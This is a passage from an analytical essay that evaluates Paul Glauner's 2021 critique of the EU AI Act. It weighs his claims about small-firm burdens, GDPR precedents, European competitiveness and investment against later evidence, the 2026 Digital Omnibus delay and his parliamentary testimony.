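The high-risk duties do not apply yet, so nobody can check the forecasts against full compliance costs. Whatever companies spent on these duties in 2025 and 2026 was for preparation, much of it before they had the technical standards describing how to comply.

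### Relief for small firms

Article 55 of the draft offered small providers information events, lower fees for conformity assessment, priority access to sandboxes and, where appropriate, a contact point for questions. Most of them would have gained little from the lower fees, because a provider that assesses its own system pays no assessment fee.

The legislators went further in the final Act. Small firms can use a simplified form for the technical documentation and generally enter sandboxes free of charge, and the smallest can run a simplified quality management system. The biggest change is to fines. In the draft, the maximum for breaking most high-risk duties was €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever was higher, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million could in theory have been fined €20 million. The draft required authorities to consider a firm's size, but it set no lower maximum for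 small firms. The Act limits such fines to €15 million or 3% of turnover and applies the lower figure to small and medium-sized firms, so the same firm now risks at most €300,000.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May 2026, as Köver (2026) reported in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*. The Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council had given its final approval by 29 June, when EUbusiness published *Final green light for simpler,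 streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

The amendments also removed overlapping safety rules for machinery, the kind of duplication Glauner had warned about. They simplified obligations for smaller organisations too, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry found the EU's wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far.

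Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the Act overregulation, was also disappointed. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and writes that Brussels only gave itself more time. She is mostly right about providers of hiring tools, who will face largely the same duties sixteen months later, but the change is real for machine builders.

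In December 2025, in a separate revision of the medical device rules, the Commission also proposed moving medical devices into the group of products, such as cars and aircraft, to which the AI Act does not directly apply. This would be close to what Glauner asked for in 2021, at least for medical devices, his main example.

Glauner's prediction that the law would make safety-critical AI in healthcare "almost impossible" cannot be judged before August 2028. The medical device rules, which already contain most of the same duties, have not had that effect. Researchers in the Netherlands counted 100 CE-marked AI products for radiology in 2020 and 173 a few years later. However, some of those products entered the market under older, looser rules, and none has yet had to meet the AI Act's requirements for training data.

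## European competitiveness and the paper's reception

Glauner's last objection is that the proposal would hurt European companies more than their competitors. He argues that large US cloud providers have the people and money to make their services comply with the GDPR, and can pay any fines or avoid them through long court cases. He writes that the GDPR was partly an attempt to limit these providers' power, and that "exactly the opposite has occurred". He expects the AI rules to have the same effect, and fears that Chinese corporations could buy European companies in every sector or push them out of the market.

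The argument depends on compliance being largely a fixed cost, although Glauner does not say so. A provider writes the documentation for a system once, however many copies it sells. If that work costs €200,000, it adds €20,000 per copy for a company that sells ten copies and €20 for one that sells ten thousand.

### The GDPR as a precedent

Glauner's only source on the GDPR's effects is a Bloomberg column by Leonid Bershidsky. Glauner's reference list gives the year as 2021, but the date in the column's web address is 14 November 2018, less than six months after the GDPR began to apply. The address also mentions Facebook, which does not sell cloud services. Glauner's account of the law's purpose is imprecise too. Article 1 of the GDPR gives its aims as protecting people's personal data and letting data move freely within the EU. Neither aim concerns American companies, though some politicians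 hoped that common rules would help European ones.

Economists have since produced better evidence, and much of it supports him on small firms.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside technology companies, such as advertising and analytics services, more than 27,000 popular websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these companies for visitors from the EU. They tended to keep the biggest ones, so market concentration rose by 17%, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. By the end of 2018 the effect had disappeared overall but persisted in advertising.

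Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found a larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store. The number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the lost apps probably had few users, so the fall in new apps is the more worrying result.

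Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the US in a 2018 working paper. After the GDPR took effect, European technology start-ups closed about 18% fewer deals relative to American ones, and the average deal was about 40% smaller. Their data ended a few months later, so some investors may only have delayed investing.

None of these studies covers cloud providers, which are Glauner's example. The market research firm Synergy estimates that European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. That fits his claim, but Synergy attributes the fall mainly to American companies' much larger spending on data centres, which they would probably have built even without the GDPR.

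### From privacy law to AI law

The most common reply to Glauner is that the AI rules bind foreign companies too. Wörsdörfer (2023), in *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act*, quotes the draft's Article 2, which covered anyone who put an AI system on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established within the Union". A Chinese company selling a hiring tool in Germany would therefore have had the same duties as a German one. The Martens Centre (2021), a think tank linked to Europe's centre-right parties, wrote that EU policymakers also hoped to nudge other countries to adopt similar rules.

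This reply is weaker than it looks, because the GDPR also binds foreign companies and market concentration still rose. Equal duties can favour large firms, but they do so regardless of nationality. High fixed costs would also help Siemens and SAP, and would hurt a small American start-up that wanted European customers.

A stronger version of Glauner's argument would compare start-ups' home markets. A European start-up usually looks for its first customers in Europe, so it has to comply before it has much revenue, while an American one can grow at home and pay for European compliance later. Glauner does not make this point, and none of the three GDPR studies tests it directly.

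Companies can also pass some of the cost on to customers. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that prices in the EU may rise by about as much as the cost of developing a high-risk system does. If every seller in the EU faces similar costs, buyers such as hospitals and employers would pay part of them, and European providers would lose less business to foreign ones.

The AI Act's high-risk duties affect a small part of the market, whereas the GDPR affects almost every company that holds personal data. For general-purpose models, the pattern is the opposite of what Glauner predicted, because the Act's heaviest duties fall on developers of the most capable models, most of which are American or Chinese. France, Germany and Italy nevertheless shared his fear. In November 2023 they proposed replacing binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct, partly to protect the French company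 Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha.

Large companies may gain more from writing the technical standards than from being able to afford them. Wörsdörfer warns that industry has strong influence in the standards bodies and that the market power of the biggest technology companies makes this worse. At a Bundestag hearing in May 2024, Robert Kilian, a board member of the German AI Association, said some types of company were not properly represented on the standards committees and urged small and medium-sized German firms to take part (*Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung*, 2024).

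Glauner later also criticized the GDPR for uneven enforcement. In an August 2024 interview with GDToday, *German AI expert explores boundaries between innovation and regulation*, he said that Germany enforced the law strictly while Luxembourg and the Baltic states were more lenient, which led companies to consider moving their headquarters. Lawmakers could reduce this supervision problem without dropping the rules, and they largely did so for general-purpose AI models by putting the Commission in charge.

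### Other reasons for Europe's lag

In its 2020 White Paper, the Commission put investment in AI in 2016 at about €3.2 billion in Europe, €6.5 billion in Asia and €12.1 billion in North America. Glauner complains that the White Paper never mentions China and that its planned investments are negligible next to Chinese ones. His complaint about money is reasonable, but neither the GDPR, which applied from 2018, nor the AI Act created the gap, because it already existed in 2016. Chinese companies were also taking over European firms before either law applied. The appliance maker Midea bought KUKA, a Bavarian robot manufacturer, in 2016 and 2017.

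A lack of capital is probably a bigger obstacle. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, reported to the Commission in 2024 that the EU raised only 5% of the world's venture capital, against 52% in the US and 40% in China. He also blamed regulation and counted about 100 EU laws aimed at technology. Nicole Büttner-Thiel of the German Startups Association told the Bundestag that German companies invested about half as much in AI as American ones.

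Computing power is just as unequally distributed. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the US had about three quarters of the computing performance in their worldwide sample of AI supercomputers, and China had 15%.

Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive who now invests in technology companies, thinks Europe lacks capital and a unified market rather than talent, according to Constantin (2026) in *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*. He also said the AI Act could put European AI companies at a significant disadvantage, and pointed out that Germany alone has 17 data protection authorities.

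Glauner now gives a more mixed explanation than in 2021. In the early 2026 press briefing that the Science Media Center transcribed, he said many German start-ups move to the US partly because of regulation and partly because venture capital is easier to get there. He said the law keeps German insurers, which manage trillions of euros, from putting that money into venture capital. He also named energy costs as an obstacle to building large language models in Germany. He was fairly optimistic overall, and cited studies he had worked on that ranked Germany between fifth and seventh in the world on measures such as the number of AI companies and experts.

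### A European Hightech Agenda

Most of Glauner's recommendations for public spending follow Bavaria's Hightech Agenda. He praises its AI degree courses, the rural AI transfer centres that help local companies use research, and DeinHaus 4.0, a project on technology that helps people live at home for longer. He does not say what a European version would cost, who would run it or how anyone would measure its success.

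Bavaria planned to spend about €3.5 billion and create 1,000 professorships. The EU has roughly 34 times as many people, so an EU programme of the same size per person would cost about €120 billion and need 34,000 professors. The EU could not order such a programme on its own, because its member states run their own universities.

Glauner cites a press article by Éanna Kelly for the idea of a research institute modelled on CERN. CLAIRE, a network of European AI researchers, had been asking for something similar since 2018. In November 2025 the Commission launched a pilot called RAISE, which it had promoted as a "CERN for AI". RAISE connects existing laboratories and has no central site. The pilot has €107 million, while CERN spends more than a billion Swiss francs a year.

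The EU has put more money into computing. The EU and its member states have chosen 19 sites for AI Factories, supercomputing centres where start-ups and researchers can train models. In February 2025 the Commission also announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for a few very large data centres. Private investors had pledged most of the €200 billion, so that figure is a poor guide to how much public money the EU will spend.

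Some of what Glauner asked for already existed in the Digital Europe Programme, which he does not mention. The Parliament approved the programme eight days after the Commission published its AI proposal, with about €2.1 billion for AI and €580 million for advanced digital skills up to 2027. It also helps to pay for more than a hundred Digital Innovation Hubs, which advise small firms on technology, much as Bavaria's transfer centres do. The EU went on to regulate AI and invest in it at the same time, so his recommendations are compatible with the law he opposed.

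### Little notice, familiar complaints

The paper seems to have attracted little attention from other researchers. Wörsdörfer's 2023 review of criticism of the draft regulation lists about 120 works but not Glauner's. One omission proves little, but other scholars had few reasons to cite the paper, since it contains no new data or close legal analysis and the published version is behind a paywall.

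Wörsdörfer starts from ordoliberalism, a German school of economics that favours competitive markets under firm rules set by the state. Like Glauner, he worries about the power of large technology companies, but he wants a stricter law. He asks for outside audits of all high-risk systems, better-funded authorities, and a right for people harmed by AI to complain and seek redress.

The best-known academic critics of 2021 also wanted more protection. Smuha and colleagues objected that the Commission had not ensured that AI systems that interfere with fundamental rights would face demanding tests of necessity and proportionality. But like Glauner, they expected conflicts with existing laws, including the GDPR and the EU's rules for investment firms. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought it sensible to set different rules for different levels of risk, but feared that the regulation would stop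 member states from adopting legitimate AI policies. Glauner had almost the opposite concern, that companies would face too many rules.

Other responses to the draft regulation were more positive. *Machines Learning the Rule of Law* (Verfassungsblog, 2021) reported a warm welcome for it across the EU and from the US. The AI: Futures and Responsibility team at the University of Cambridge broadly supported it.

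Glauner's views were more common in politics and business. In December 2023 Bavaria's digital minister, Fabian Mehring, warned that the Act would hold back companies and that the EU was causing itself to fall behind, according to the state government's press release *Digitalminister Mehring warnt vor „Bürokratiefrust statt Innovationslust“* (2023). Many people were making this complaint by then, and nothing suggests that Mehring took it from Glauner.

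### Testimony from 2022 to 2026

Glauner had more success with parliaments. In May 2022 he spoke in Luxembourg at the launch of a research service for members of the national parliament. According to his university's press release, *THD-Expertise auch in Luxemburg gefragt* (2022), he made almost the same case as at the hearing a year earlier.

By 15 May 2024 the Parliament had passed the AI Act and the Council was about to do so. Glauner told the Bundestag's digital committee that he was still firmly convinced the EU did not need it. Now that the Act was a reality, he said, Germany should implement it cheaply, practically and in a way that encouraged innovation. He said companies were making investment decisions for years ahead and needed clarity quickly. He wanted checklists, and he wanted authorities that knew their own sectors to supervise AI, rather than a single AI authority or the data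 protection offices. He added that the EU should amend the Act or, if necessary, repeal it.

Some of his criticism that day was inaccurate or overstated. He said the text had grown from 120 pages to 450, but much of the difference came from layout, and the EU's Official Journal later printed the law on 144 pages. He also said that its requirements for general-purpose AI would prevent open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. But the Parliament's text already exempted most open-source models from the documentation duties, except those with systemic risks.

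Glauner's warning about lawsuits was better founded. He thought a wave of civil claims was a much greater danger than authorities banning everything, and said some law firms were already using frightening scenarios to attract clients. The legislators had added the Act to the EU directive on collective lawsuits, so consumer associations can sue over violations. Wörsdörfer had called for this kind of private enforcement.

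The other business representatives at the hearing were less hostile to the law. Büttner-Thiel said her association welcomed a comprehensive legal framework in principle but feared a serious competitive disadvantage if Germany implemented it badly. Kilian, from the association in which Glauner had held office, talked about supervision, testing and standards, and did not ask for repeal.

At the press briefing in early 2026, the moderator asked Glauner for an example of the Act holding back innovation. He said that companies hear something is banned or restricted and give up on AI out of fear. He said he tells them to go ahead because the bans are manageable, and to work with their trade associations on checklists for the rest of the rules. In 2021 he had written that the bans left everyone uncertain.

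Christiane Wendehorst, the Viennese law professor on the same panel, also thought that much of the damage came from how people talked about the law. She told the Science Media Center that the Commission had wanted to avoid a second GDPR, but that the public now saw a "Regulierungsmonster" (regulatory monster) that made AI development in Europe impossible. She said this view was simply untrue, though she had several criticisms of the law herself. Glauner's 2021 paper had described the proposal in similar terms to the public's, at least for safety-critical uses. If fear now keeps companies away from AI, warnings like his may have contributed to it.

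Wendehorst also said that the Act's duty to train staff in AI had caused panic among companies and a boom for consultants. Glauner mentioned his own consulting business during the briefing. He declared on the background page, *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*, that he saw no conflict of interest.

In March 2026 the Bundestag's digital committee asked Glauner for his opinion on the German law that would put the Act into practice. In his written statement, he welcomed the government's decisions to add no requirements of its own and to give existing authorities much of the supervision. But he called the division of work among them inherently problematic, because a start-up might prefer a country with a single contact point. This is hard to reconcile with his rejection of a single authority in 2024, unless one office takes all the questions and passes them on to specialists.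 In 2021 he had presented the expertise regulators would need as an impossible expense, but now he called adequate staff and funding for them essential.

Glauner was sceptical about regulatory sandboxes. He wrote that they had often had only limited effects in other countries, because participants still have to meet all the requirements and are merely spared fines, but he named no country or study. The AI Act offers slightly more than he suggested, since companies can use the authority's report on their sandbox project to help show that they comply. There is also some evidence against him from finance. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020) that young financial firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the British regulator's sandbox, compared with firms that had not entered. However, British regulators could relax some of their own rules for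 participants, which authorities generally cannot do under the AI Act.
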